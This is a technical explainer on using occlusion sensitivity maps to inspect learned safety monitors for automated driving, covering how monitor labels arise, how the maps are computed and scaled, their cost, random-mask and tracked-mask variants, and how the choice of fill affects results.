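# Occlusion sensitivity maps for safety monitors of driving scenes

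## What a driving monitor decides and what an occlusion map asks

An occlusion sensitivity map is a heatmap that shows which parts of an image a model's output depends on. To make one, a developer hides a small part of the image, runs the model again, records how much the output changes, and repeats this across the whole image. In driving, developers can use these maps to inspect a safety monitor, a learned model that runs alongside a driving system and judges whether the current scene, or the system's behaviour in it, is safe. Few people have published occlusion maps for driving safety monitors, and much of what researchers know about the technique comes from general image classifiers.

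Suppose a frame from a front camera shows a car about twenty metres ahead with its brake lights on and a construction crane behind the houses to the left. The monitor outputs "critical". An engineer reviewing the recording wants to know whether the braking car or the crane caused that output, but the output is consistent with both explanations. If many of the critical scenes in the training data happened to come from building sites, a network could reach good accuracy by responding to cranes. A crane would then be a shortcut, a feature that goes with the label in the training data but does not make a scene dangerous. A monitor that responds to cranes will raise alarms beside quiet building sites and may miss a braking car on an open road.

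### From frame to verdict

The monitor computes a criticality score from its input and classifies the input as critical if the score is at or above a threshold, and as safe otherwise. In a neural network with two output classes, the score is usually the softmax value of the critical class, which lies between 0 and 1. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) warn against treating this value as a probability. Softmax only normalises the network's outputs, and it often gives overconfident predictions.

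A lower threshold catches more dangerous scenes but raises more false alarms. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, Kuhn (2022) set the threshold at 0.45 instead of 0.5 for a driving monitor that used only the car's own motion, reasoning that a missed failure is worse than a needless warning. At that setting, the monitor caught 80.0 per cent of the failures. The need to keep the system available favours a higher threshold. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) holds that a good runtime monitor makes the system safer without making it less available, so it should intervene only when necessary.

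An occlusion map shows how much the score changes when part of the frame is hidden, whether or not the verdict changes. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the frame with the braking car scores 0.95. Hiding the car lowers the score to 0.60, a large fall that makes the map bright over the car, but the verdict is still critical. In another frame that scores 0.52, hiding a patch of hedge might lower the score to 0.48 and flip the verdict, although the fall is only 0.04. An engineer who asks what caused the verdict has to decide whether she means what greatly lowers the score or what flips the verdict.

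A single frame shows brake lights but not how fast the gap is closing, so designers often give the monitor several frames, and sometimes the speed of the ego vehicle (the one that carries the camera and the monitor). The occlusion map covers only the pixels, so if a low speed reading pushed the score up, hiding patches of the image one at a time may leave the score high, and the map will then be dark nearly everywhere.

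### What the labels teach

A network learns what "critical" means from labeled examples, so the meaning depends on why a person or a program marked the training scenes as critical. The labels usually come from collisions in a simulator, errors of the driving model, takeovers by a safety driver, and ratings. These sources would not all give the frame with the braking car the same label.

A simulator has exact positions for everything, so it can label a scene critical if the ego vehicle hits something within the next few seconds. If the simulator also supplies distances, a developer can test whether a monitor's score rises as an agent gets closer to an obstacle, which yes-or-no labels test much less well. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) compares the output of a learned failure classifier with the simulator's own distance function, and falls back on yes-or-no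 failure labels where no such function exists. Collision labels also depend on the policy that drives the vehicle in the simulator. The braking-car frame counts as safe if the policy brakes promptly, but as critical if it reacts slowly.

A monitor can also be trained on the driving model's errors. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) trained a driving model to predict a human driver's speed and steering angle, and a monitor of the same design to predict when the driving model would go wrong. Both networks took as input four camera frames a quarter of a second apart, together with recent speed and steering. About 150,000 sequences filmed in Switzerland were split into three equal parts, one to train the driving model, one to train the monitor and one to test both. The monitor needed separate training data because a driving model makes too few mistakes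 on its own training data to show where it would fail on new data.

A scene is labeled hazardous if the model fails at any moment between now and two seconds ahead. Let $A$ and $S$ be the human's steering angle and speed, and $\hat{A}$ and $\hat{S}$ the model's. The model counts as failing if $|A-\hat{A}| \ge T_a$ or $|S-\hat{S}| \ge T_s$. Hecker and colleagues tried three settings of the tolerances $T_a$ and $T_s$, from 5 degrees and 2 km/h to 10 degrees and 5 km/h, and trained a separate monitor for each.

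They measured how many failures disappear if a human takes the wheel in the scenes with the highest scores, and compared this with a system that calls on the human at regular intervals for the same total time. They did not report accuracy in the ordinary sense. With the human driving a quarter of the time, the gain in safety over regular calls was 19.0 per cent under the strictest tolerance and 153.7 per cent under the loosest. They suggest that noise is one reason for the gap, because at a tolerance of 2 km/h, small fluctuations in the recorded speed can decide the label.

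Such a monitor learns where the driving model's actions differ from a human's, which is only loosely related to danger. The driving model often failed at intersections, partly because it had no route to indicate whether the driver meant to turn. An empty junction on a clear day can therefore be labeled "hazardous". Conversely, if the driving model slows for the braking car just as the human did, the frame is labeled "safe" however small the gap. Hecker and colleagues also conceded that the reason for a hazardous verdict was often hard to find, the same problem the engineer faced in the opening scene, and left it to future work.

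Failures defined by takeovers again depend partly on human judgement. Kuhn had six months of recordings from BMW's prototype automated cars on roads around Munich, with a safety driver always at the wheel. They contained 2,549 disengagements, when control returned to the human. He used the ten seconds before each one as a failure and sampled an equal number of undisturbed ten-second stretches as successes, for a total of over 14 hours of driving. Some disengagements happened because the driver distrusted what the car was doing. In others, the car's own safety system handed back control, and the causes could include too small a distance to another vehicle, low confidence in a detected object, or poor sensor input. Kuhn notes that not every disengagement would have ended in a crash.

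His image-based monitor took four greyscale frames, each a second apart, and subtracted each from the next, so that moving cars stood out and unchanging road went mostly to zero. The three difference images became the colour channels of one picture, which went into a standard image classifier pretrained on everyday photographs. The best classifier, ResNet50, was correct in 83.6 per cent of cases. On a somewhat larger set, with another month of driving and 2,624 disengagements, its accuracy was 85.1 per cent. Averaging its score with those of two other monitors, one fed with the car's motion and one with its planned path, raised accuracy to 89.1 per cent. Seven seconds ahead, the combined monitor detected over 86 per cent of takeovers, with a false positive rate below 15 per cent. *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (2022), a journal paper on the version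 that combines only camera and motion, reports an accuracy above 85 per cent at seven seconds, with a false positive rate of 20 per cent.

These are good numbers for the time, but half of the test sequences ended in a takeover, and takeovers are much rarer in ordinary driving. If one stretch in a hundred led to a takeover, a monitor with an 86 per cent hit rate and a 15 per cent false positive rate would be right about once in eighteen alarms. Most of the maps an engineer examined for those alarms would therefore be maps of false alarms.

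Kuhn's averaging also shrinks the effects shown in any occlusion map of the combined monitor. The image contributes a third of the score, so if hiding a car lowers the image-based score from 0.9 to 0.3 and the other two inputs stay the same, the combined score falls by only 0.2. Each final score is also an average over the last thirty predictions, so a change to one prediction moves it by a thirtieth of that change. It makes more sense to map the raw image-based score.

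Two results in the thesis bear on what a monitor learns from takeover labels. First, Kuhn ran two older methods on the same BMW recordings, one using the disagreement between the car's steering and a second steering network, the other using the spread among five copies of a steering network. They reached 56.6 and 63.1 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Neither was trained on takeovers, so both were bound to do worse than monitors that were, but the size of the gap suggests that trouble with steering is a poor proxy for a driver's decision to take over. Second, the motion-based monitor's mistakes fell largely on slow successes and fast failures. Cars tended to slow down in the last three seconds before a disengagement, and Kuhn infers that the monitor had learned to treat low speed as a sign of failure. The image-based monitor made a similar pattern of mistakes, perhaps because a slow car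 produces smaller differences between frames. Low speed does predict takeovers in these data, but it does not make a scene dangerous, since a careful human also drives slowly when approaching a crossing.

Perhaps the most direct way to get training scores for a monitor is to have a person rate how dangerous each scene is, and a model can now do this instead. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) uses a vision-language model, which takes images and answers in text, to rate driving scenes for training a driving policy. The model checks whether the rear of a car, a wall or a large truck blocks the view, considers the moving and static objects in the scene, and gives a number between anchor points such as 0.7 for "standard" and 0.8 for "safe". Higher numbers mean safer scenes, so the scale has to be reversed to serve as a criticality score. The paper includes examples where the estimate failed or was inaccurate.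 A monitor trained on such ratings would learn the rater's mistakes along with how the rater judges danger. The model's written reasons can't replace an occlusion map, because they are more output from the same model and don't measure what its rating depends on.

### Where these monitors stand among others

Recent surveys use "monitor" for a wider range of systems. Ferreira and colleagues divide monitors of perception networks into internal ones, which are part of the network, and external ones, which run separately and draw on the network's inputs, inner activations, outputs or other sensors. They class the work of Kuhn and his co-authors as external monitoring of inputs, and call it "introspection" because it learns from a system's own past failures. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) also sorts monitors by whether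 they use inputs, inner representations or outputs, but its narrower definition excludes monitors that need training-time data, including both driving monitors described above.

The sixteen methods in their overview, from 2019 to 2024, mostly flag inputs unlike the training data rather than judge whether a scene is dangerous. Ferreira and colleagues point out that unfamiliar data can be safe and familiar data can be dangerous. A camel beside an empty road is unfamiliar but not necessarily dangerous, while a car braking hard in front is dangerous but common. An occlusion map of an unfamiliarity detector would show which parts of the image affect the detector's unfamiliarity score, so an engineer should not read it as a map of hazards.

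### Hidden on the road and hidden for a test

In driving research, "occlusion" also means that something in the scene hides a hazard from the camera, as a parked van can hide a child. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) calls this a latent risk and argues that a system cannot learn a direct mapping from dangerous objects to safe actions when the objects are not visible in its training data. *OnCue* (2026) generates simulated conflicts of this sort and searches up to 1,316 manoeuvres for a safe way out. It runs the search twice, starting once from the moment the road user comes into view and once from the moment the road user would have been visible if the things hiding it were transparent. In some of the conflicts, the search finds a safe manoeuvre only from the earlier start.

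When a developer masks a car in a recording, the car underneath is still braking. A drop in the score therefore tells the developer about the monitor and isn't an error about the scene. A test mask can also cover an object that blocks the camera's view. For example, a monitor may give a high score to a parked van because vans hide pedestrians. Masking the van then lowers the score, so the map is bright over it even though the van will never move. A large flat mask might also resemble a blocked view, and a model that checks for blocked views, like the one in *VLM-SAFE*, could respond to the mask itself.

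A driving model and its monitor are separate functions, even if they take the same frame, so each has its own heatmap. A heatmap of a steering network shows which parts of the frame affect the steering angle. On a straight road, these may well be the lane markings. It doesn't show why the monitor's score was high. For that, the engineer with the braking car needs a heatmap of the monitor's own score. The two maps are easy to confuse because some monitors take the driving model's heatmap as input, as in earlier work by Mohseni and colleagues that Kuhn describes.

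### Two other heatmaps

Two other common heatmaps, gradient saliency and class activation mapping, are made without hiding any part of the image. Gradient saliency takes the derivative of the score $S$ with respect to each pixel $x_i$ and plots its size, $|\partial S/\partial x_i|$. This shows how much the score would respond to a tiny change in that pixel. When the score is already near 1, the response can be close to zero even if removing the whole car would lower the score. Class activation mapping uses the network's last convolutional layer, which produces coarse grids $A_k$, each marking where some learned feature occurs. The map is their weighted sum, $\sum_k w_k A_k(u,v)$, where the weights $w_k$ connect each feature to the predicted class. This method needs a network with a single layer after those grids, but a variant, Grad-CAM, handles other networks by taking its weights from gradients.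 Both methods need access to the network's internals and take about one forward and one backward pass. An occlusion map needs only the ability to run the monitor, but it takes many runs, and its result depends on what the developer puts in place of the hidden pixels.

The crane in the opening scene comes from the class activation maps Kuhn made of his driving monitors (Grad-CAM for one of them). On one frame before a takeover, with a crane, a traffic light and a car ahead, all four of his networks correctly predicted a failure. ResNet50's map was bright on the traffic light and the car, while the smaller ResNet18's map put more weight on the crane. Kuhn considered the crane a sensible cue because it indicates a construction site. He may be right when the task is predicting takeovers, but the crane looks more like a shortcut for judging danger. He showed maps for only four frames, all correctly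 classified, and judged them by whether the bright regions made sense. To find out whether ResNet18's score would fall without the crane, someone would have to hide the crane and run the monitor again.

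## Computing the map step by step

An occlusion map tests the effect of hiding each part of the frame, so it covers objects like the crane that an engineer would only think to hide if she already suspected them.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus described the technique for a general image classifier that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. They wanted to know whether the network found the object or relied on the surroundings. They slid a grey square across each photograph and recorded the network's output at each position. On a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face.

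Zeiler and Fergus's photograph of a car shows why it helps to rerun the network with parts of the image covered, as well as inspect its activations. The most active feature in the top convolutional layer responded to lettering on the car, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. A developer who had looked only at that feature would have wrongly picked the lettering as the most important part. Zeiler and Fergus printed three such photographs, which are enough to introduce the method but too few to show how often a classifier relies on an object's surroundings.

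### Scanning the frame

To map a driving monitor, the developer first runs it on the full frame and keeps the criticality score. She then covers a square window in the top left corner with a fill such as grey, runs the monitor again, and subtracts the new score from the old one. She moves the window to the right by the stride and repeats the test, row by row, until the window reaches the bottom right corner. For each window she stores

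$$S(u) = f(x) - f(x_{u \leftarrow b}).$$

Here $x$ is the original frame, $f$ is the function that turns a frame into a criticality score, $u$ is the set of pixels inside the window, and $b$ is the fill. The term $x_{u \leftarrow b}$ is the frame with the pixels in $u$ replaced by the fill. The fill and window size can change the map a great deal, and the next section covers both.

If the stride is smaller than the window, neighbouring windows overlap and a pixel gets several results. The developer usually averages them:

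$$M(p) = \frac{1}{n(p)} \sum_{u \ni p} S(u),$$

where $M(p)$ is the value of the map at pixel $p$ and $n(p)$ is the number of windows that contain $p$. With a window of 40 pixels and a stride of 20, four windows cover each pixel away from the edges. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), which applied the technique to brain signals, used the same half-window overlap and reports that it reduced abrupt jumps between neighbouring positions.

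Averaging also spreads an object's effect beyond its outline. Suppose a distant pedestrian fills one 20-by-20 cell of the grid, the score falls by 0.4 whenever a window covers her, and nothing else in the frame matters. All four windows over her cell contain her, so the map shows 0.4 there. Each cell directly beside, above or below hers shares two of its four windows with her cell, so it shows 0.2. Each diagonal neighbour shares one, so it shows 0.1. The map therefore has a blob 60 pixels wide around a person 20 pixels wide, and the kerb next to her looks half as important as she does, although it has no effect on the score.

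Some software makes this coarseness hard to see. The MathWorks MATLAB function *occlusionSensitivity* sets the mask to 20 per cent of the image size and the stride to 10 per cent by default. On a frame of 640 by 360 pixels, with full-size masks only, this gives a 9 by 9 grid of results. The function then interpolates between these 81 measurements to produce a smooth map with the same dimensions as the original frame, or 230,400 pixels.

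The stride should also let the window reach the edges of the frame. If a developer uses a window of 50 and a stride of 25 on the same frame, the last full window ends 15 pixels short of the right edge and 10 pixels short of the bottom. She never tests those strips, and the bottom one may show the road just in front of the car. MathWorks' function can avoid this by letting masks extend past the edge, so the outermost masks cover less of the frame than the others.

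### What the sign means

A positive $S(u)$ means that the score fell when the developer hid the window, so the window's content was pushing the score towards critical. A negative value means that the score rose, so the content was pushing it towards safe. A green traffic light or a stretch of empty road might have a negative value. Both effects are relative to the fill, so a value of zero means that the monitor gave the same score with the fill as with the original content.

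Published maps do not all follow this convention. Zeiler and Fergus plotted the probability that remained when the grey square covered a location, so important locations have low values. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) uses each region's colour to show the result with that region hidden. The occlusion tool in MONAI, an open-source toolkit for medical imaging, also returns the remaining probability. To convert such a map, the developer subtracts each value from the full frame's score.

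The order of subtraction depends on whether a higher score means more danger or more safety. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* includes occlusion maps of safety filters, which are monitors that also replace the driving policy's action with a safer one when their value indicates danger. In that paper, a higher value means a safer scene, so hiding an obstacle should raise the value. The difference $V(x_{u \leftarrow b}) - V(x)$, where $V$ is the filter's value, therefore gives a map with the sign convention used here.

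Taking absolute values before averaging also discards the sign. The study of brain signals did this, which is reasonable for finding out which channels matter. But a driving monitor's map would then give the same colour to a braking car that raises the alarm and a green light that suppresses it.

### Falls in the score and flips of the verdict

In this invented example, a monitor gives a frame a score of 0.82. The threshold is 0.5, so the verdict is critical. The developer hides four regions, one at a time.

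| Hidden region | Score when hidden | Fall in score | Verdict when hidden | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead car | 0.31 | 0.51 | safe | 2.32 |
| Road shadow | 0.60 | 0.22 | critical | 1.11 |
| Pedestrian at the kerb | 0.74 | 0.08 | critical | 0.47 |
| Sky | 0.83 | −0.01 | critical | −0.07 |

Hiding a region flips a critical verdict if $S(u) > f(x) - \tau$, where $\tau$ is the threshold. Here the margin is 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32, and only hiding the lead car lowers the score by more than that, by 0.51. A map of verdict flips would therefore show only the car.

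That map would be easy to read, but only the map of score changes shows that hiding the shadow lowers the score almost three times as much as hiding the pedestrian does. A shadow isn't dangerous in itself, so this could be a sign of a shortcut, which an engineer should know about.

A flip map also changes with the threshold, even if the network stays the same. At a threshold of 0.65, the margin shrinks to 0.17 and covering the shadow also flips the verdict. At 0.30, nothing flips it, because the frame still scores 0.31 without the car. The score changes are the same at all three thresholds. An engineer who wants to know why this alarm went off needs the flips at the threshold in use, while one checking what the network has learned needs the score changes.

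When the original verdict is safe, the flips occur where $S(u)$ is negative. If a frame scores 0.45 and hiding a green light raises the score to 0.55, then $S(u)$ is −0.10 and the verdict changes to critical. A developer who discards negative values will not find the regions that keep the verdict safe, which she needs when the monitor has missed a danger.

Next to each probability map, Zeiler and Fergus printed a map similar to the flip map, which showed the most probable label for each position of the square. In the photograph of the Pomeranian, the label changed to "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face but not the ball. MONAI's tool returns a similar image. With two classes, however, the most probable class is the one above 0.5, which may differ from the monitor's verdict. Kuhn set his threshold at 0.45, so his monitor would still classify a masked frame with a score of 0.47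 as critical, but an image of the most probable class would show it as safe.

### Log-odds and saturation

The last column of the table uses log-odds, $L(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, instead of the score $p$. The log-odds are 1.52 for the full frame and −0.80 for the frame without the car, a drop of 2.32. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of zero.

The four regions have the same order in both columns because every fall starts from the same full-frame score and log-odds always rise when the score rises. The choice of scale can therefore change how bright one window looks next to another, but not which of two windows in the same frame has the larger effect. It can also change the order of pixels after averaging over overlapping windows, as well as comparisons between frames.

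Comparisons between frames are most easily misleading when a score is close to 1. Suppose a frame scores 0.999 and hiding a truck lowers this to 0.98. The fall is only 0.019, which would be almost invisible on a colour scale from 0 to 1. In log-odds it is about 3.0, more than the fall for the lead car in the table, because the odds have dropped from 999 to 1 to 49 to 1. The same fall from a score of 0.60 is only 0.08 in log-odds. Saturation is this compression of changes near 0 and 1 on the probability scale. It is likely to be common in driving monitors, since softmax tends to give overconfident scores.

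In a network with two outputs, the log-odds are the difference between the two logits, the values that go into the softmax: $L = z_{\text{critical}} - z_{\text{safe}}$. The developer should compute them from the logits rather than from the score, because a very high score may round to exactly 1, which makes the log-odds infinite. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) also defines occlusion for image classifiers as a difference of logits, but uses only the logit of the class in question. For a monitor with two outputs, this can miss part of the effect. If hiding a car raises the safe logit and leaves the critical logit unchanged, the paper's formula gives zero even though the criticality score has fallen.

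Ready-made tools can convert the network's output incorrectly. MONAI's occlusion tool can apply either a softmax or a sigmoid, and it chooses between them by the number of channels in the input image. A monitor with one output and a colour input image would therefore get a softmax over a single number. The result is always 1, so the map would be flat. The developer can avoid this by switching the conversion off or supplying her own.

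Log-odds magnify small fluctuations in scores near 0 and 1, and a large fall in log-odds may not change the verdict. The frame without the truck, for example, still scores 0.98, far above any threshold a developer is likely to set. It therefore makes sense to keep the raw scores alongside any log-odds map.

Some developers may prefer the relative change, $S(u)/f(x)$, the fall as a share of the original score. For the lead car this is 0.51/0.82, or 62 per cent. Within one frame, it divides every value by the same number, so the pattern does not change. Across frames, it exaggerates effects in scenes that the monitor rates as safe. A fall from 0.02 to 0.01 is a relative change of 50 per cent, even though the original score was far too low to trigger an alarm.

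Plotting software can cause a similar exaggeration when it scales the colours of each map to that map's largest value. A frame in which no window changes the score by more than 0.01 then gets a bright red spot like the one in the frame with the lead car. Using the same fixed colour scale for all frames prevents this.

### What a map costs

For a frame of width $W$ and height $H$, a square window of side $w$ and a stride $v$, the number of windows is

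$$T = \left(\left\lfloor \frac{W-w}{v} \right\rfloor + 1\right)\left(\left\lfloor \frac{H-w}{v} \right\rfloor + 1\right).$$

The brackets mean rounding down. A frame of 640 by 360 pixels with a window of 40 and a stride of 20 requires 31 × 17 = 527 runs, one per window, plus one for the full frame.

*Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* reports an inference time of 16.1 milliseconds for a filter built on DINOv2, a pretrained vision network, so a map that needs 527 runs in sequence would take about 8.5 seconds. The reported time includes predicting the next state and working out a safe action, so a run that only produces a score should be somewhat faster. *LSRE* (2025) reports a median of 9.44 milliseconds per frame for a learned monitor of driving risks on different hardware, or about 5 seconds per map. It also reports 2,917 milliseconds for a vision-language model,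 which would take over 25 minutes per map.

These times are acceptable for an engineer reviewing a recording but far too long for a moving car. According to *LSRE*, perception and planning typically run 10 to 20 times a second, so 85 to 170 new frames would arrive before the 8.5-second map was finished.

The stride greatly affects how long the map takes to compute. With a stride of 40, the windows no longer overlap, and the map needs 144 runs, or 2.3 seconds at 16.1 milliseconds each. With a stride of 10, it needs 2,013 runs and 32 seconds. Hiding every pixel separately would take 230,400 runs, or about an hour. Stefani and colleagues note that pixel-by-pixel masking can take several hours per image. Masking at that level is probably not worth the time, since hiding a single pixel is unlikely to change the monitor's output.

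The size of the window limits how sharp the map can be, however short the stride. If the window is large enough to cover a cyclist and the car behind him, many positions will cover both. Smaller windows separate them better, but each hides less of the car and may have no effect on the score.

The developer can save time without changing the map by running masked copies of the frame through the network in batches, since no run depends on the result of another. In a comparable task, *A Lightweight Multimodal Vision-Language Framework for Early-Stage Anatomical Green Fruit Classification* (2026) classified a sliding window of patches from an orchard photograph. Classifying one patch at a time took about 20 seconds per photograph, while batches of 64 on an NVIDIA T4 processor took 3 to 4 seconds. A similar speedup would reduce the 8.5 seconds for the map to between 1.3 and 1.7 seconds. On a Jetson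 Nano, a computer small enough to fit in a robot, memory limited the batches to 8 patches, and each photograph took 5 to 6 seconds.

The score from each run must not depend on the other runs. Some networks contain batch normalisation, which in training mode creates such a dependence by rescaling each image using the statistics of the whole batch. The network therefore has to be in evaluation mode, which MONAI's tool sets automatically. A monitor that carries memory from one frame to the next must start every run with the same memory. Otherwise, a mask from an earlier run could affect the score of a later one.

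The developer can also reduce the number of runs. MONAI's tool lets her restrict the scan to a box, such as the part of the frame below the horizon, although she would learn nothing about the crane. For general image classifiers, Valois, Niinuma and Fukui placed more masks where the gradient of the output was large and removed masks that overlapped heavily (*Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space*, 2023). They concede that gradients are noisy and do not always indicate the most relevant features. If the monitor is saturated, the gradient of the score may be close to zero everywhere, so a developer who tries this should use the gradient of the logits.

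These counts assume that the developer hides one region at a time. To find interactions between regions, she has to test combinations, which takes many more runs. *PhaseWin* (2026) reports that for an object detector on everyday photographs, a greedy search over combinations took about 2,549 runs with 50 regions and 10,100 with 100. Hiding the regions singly would take 50 and 100 runs. The paper's faster search reduced the combination search to about 537 and 1,193 runs.

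### Random masks

*RISE* (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation; Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) replaced the sliding window with random masks that each hide about half of the image. The paper tested the method on general image classifiers. Each mask starts as a grid of 7 by 7 cells, and each cell is 1 (keep) or 0 (hide) with equal probability. The program enlarges the grid until it is slightly larger than the image, with soft transitions between cells, and crops it at a random offset so that the cell borders fall in a different place each time.

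The program then runs the classifier on each masked image and adds up the masks, giving more weight to those that left a high score. For $N$ masks $M_1, \dots, M_N$, the value at pixel $p$ is

$$R(p) = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_i)\, M_i(p),$$

where $x \odot M_i$ is the image multiplied by the mask, pixel by pixel, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average mask value. If the lead car matters, scores will tend to be high for the masks that leave it visible, so its pixels collect large weights.

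*Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, if one ignores the masks' soft edges, $R(p)$ is the average score of all masked images in which $p$ is visible. This is not a fall in the score, so zero has no special meaning. The sky above the lead car will have a clearly positive value because the monitor still gives fairly high scores to many half-hidden frames. Subtracting the average score over all masks from $R(p)$ recovers the sign. When each pixel is visible half of the time, twice this difference equals the average score with $p$ visible minus the average score with $p$ hidden. It is positive for regions that push the score towards critical and negative for those that push it towards safe, as in an ordinary occlusion map.

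Petsiuk and colleagues compared their random masks with a sliding window of 64 pixels and a stride of 8, on images of 224 by 224 pixels. Their deletion test removes pixels in order of their brightness on the map and measures how quickly the class probability falls. For ResNet50, the random masks scored 0.108 and the sliding window 0.142, where lower is better. But they used 8,000 random masks, while the sliding window needed only 441 runs, so some of the advantage may come from the additional runs. At 16.1 milliseconds per run, 8,000 masks would take more than two minutes.

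Petsiuk and colleagues wrote that their RISE maps are sometimes noisy, especially when the objects in an image vary in size, and they printed examples. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detectors, still presents RISE as a way to explain any vision model and describes its maps as smooth and free of noise. Developers should expect noise in driving scenes, which often combine a truck that fills a third of the frame with a pedestrian a few pixels wide. Using more masks reduces the random error slowly, because halving it requires four times as many.

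### Monitors that watch several frames

Many monitors take a short sequence of frames as input, so a window that stays in one place may not hide the same object in every frame. If a cyclist crosses from left to right, a square that covers him in the first frame may cover only empty road in the last. He is still visible in most of the frames, so the monitor's score hardly changes and the map makes him look unimportant.

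In *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks*, Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues (2022) move the mask along with the object. They worked on action recognition, in which a network labels clips of people diving or jumping, so none of their results come from driving. Their program places evenly spaced points across the first frame and centres a small rectangle on each. It moves each rectangle with its point through the clip using optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the image moves between frames. It stops masking when the point leaves the image. Each test hides one rectangle along its whole track.

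A moving person usually covers several rectangles, so the program also merges tracks with similar motion. It puts each track's frame-to-frame displacements into one vector $d_i$ and compares two tracks by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, $d_i \cdot d_j / (\lVert d_i \rVert \lVert d_j \rVert)$. It then merges each track with the three that match it best.

Uchiyama and colleagues scored the maps with the deletion test and its reverse, insertion, which adds pixels back in order of brightness. They subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score, so higher is better. On UCF101, a set of action clips, the tracked masks scored 0.489 and 0.507 for two networks, against 0.424 and 0.419 for a fixed block. On the larger Kinetics-700 set, the advantage was smaller, with 0.282 and 0.312 against 0.261 and 0.301. Merging the tracks contributed little, as the UCF101 scores were still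 0.482 and 0.488 without it.

They also checked how often the brightest point of the map touched a box that people had drawn around the person in the clip. The rate rose from 52.2 to 68.2 per cent for one network and from 59.7 to 74.7 per cent for the other. The increase is encouraging if the aim is maps that make sense to people, but it doesn't show that the maps describe what the network computes.

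The tracked version took 0.73 seconds per map with 196 masks, while the fixed block took 4.76 seconds. Most of the difference is probably because the fixed block covered only half of the frames, so it had to slide through time as well as across the image. Tracking objects doesn't itself make a run faster.

A further version takes 0.30 seconds by estimating the masked scores from a gradient. It computes the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel once, and then approximates the effect of each mask as

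$$f(x_{u \leftarrow b}) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x)^{\top}(x_{u \leftarrow b} - x).$$

This is accurate for small changes to the input, but replacing a whole car with grey is a large one. As with gradient saliency, if the score is saturated, the estimate is close to zero even when the true fall is large. The method also discards the regions that push the score down. On UCF101, its combined scores were lower than those of the tracked masks without the shortcut, at 0.428 and 0.460.

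Tracking will probably be harder from a moving car than in clips of people. As the ego vehicle drives forward, the scene flows outwards from the point the vehicle is heading for, so a parked van and the wall behind it move in nearly the same direction across the image. The cosine ignores speed, so the program may merge the two. A lead car at a constant distance hardly moves in the image, so the direction of its track may be mostly noise. And since all points start in the first frame, a child who steps out from behind the van halfway through the sequence has no track of her own. Tracking points backwards from the last frame would fix this, because that frame shows what the monitor has to react to.

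Monitors that take only the differences between frames as input, such as Kuhn's image-based monitor, need another approach. If the developer covers the same square with the same grey in every frame, the differences inside it are zero, and the square looks like road where nothing moves. If the square follows a car, its edges move, and the subtraction turns them into bright lines that could look like another moving vehicle. It is safer to leave the frames unchanged and set the region around the car to zero in the difference images.

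## What replaces the hidden pixels, and how large the mask is

A camera frame has no neutral value, unlike a difference image, where zero means that nothing moved. Any colour a developer puts in the hidden patch is also the colour of something on the road. A black square over the lead car removes the car but also adds a dark shape with four sharp edges, so the change in the score reflects both effects.

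To separate them, imagine a frame $x^{*}$ in which the window's content is gone and nothing has taken its place. The fall in the score is then

$$f(x) - f(x_{u \leftarrow b}) = \big[f(x) - f(x^{*})\big] + \big[f(x^{*}) - f(x_{u \leftarrow b})\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of removing the content, which the engineer wants to know, and the second is the effect of the fill. She can measure only their sum, because $x^{*}$ does not exist. Suppose that removing the car would lower the score from 0.82 to 0.40, but the black square resembles a dark vehicle and brings the score back up to 0.60. The map then shows an effect of 0.22, about half of the car's real effect of 0.42.

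The second term can be large even if the fill doesn't look like anything in particular. Few training sets contain frames with square holes, and a network's output is hard to predict for an image unlike its training data. Valois and colleagues raise this objection to ordinary occlusion maps of general image classifiers, since the score may fall because the masked image is unusual. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), which deals with medical images, makes the same point and adds that it is unclear which replacement values are neutral, so it repeats its tests with several.

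### How a fill can reorder the regions

The change in score can depend heavily on the fill, as in this toy monitor. Suppose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the score is a weighted sum of the brightness of each region. Covering a region of brightness $x$ and weight $w$ with a fill of brightness $b$ lowers the score by $w(x-b)$. The table gives this drop for two regions.

| Region | Brightness | Weight | Black fill | Grey fill | White fill |
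|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark car | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Bright sign | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.12 | −0.03 |

With black squares, the sign looks like the cause of the alarm and the car seems to reduce it slightly. With white squares, the roles are reversed. The monitor is the same in both cases, and each map correctly shows how its output changes when that colour covers the region.

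*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) works through a similar linear case, then compares 11 fills on general image classifiers, using more than 20,000 heatmaps. In the deletion test, the fill strongly affected the ranking of explanation methods, which is different from the ranking of regions within an image. Nobody seems to have made a comparable count for driving frames, so it is unknown how often changing the fill would move the brightest spot from a car to a sign.

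### The common fills on a road

Black is the most common fill, and on a road it can look like a dark vehicle, a tunnel entrance or a deep shadow. Developers often produce it by setting pixels to zero, but many networks subtract the average colour of the training images from each input image. Setting pixels to zero after that step makes them the average colour, usually a mid-grey, so developers should check which colour their code produces.

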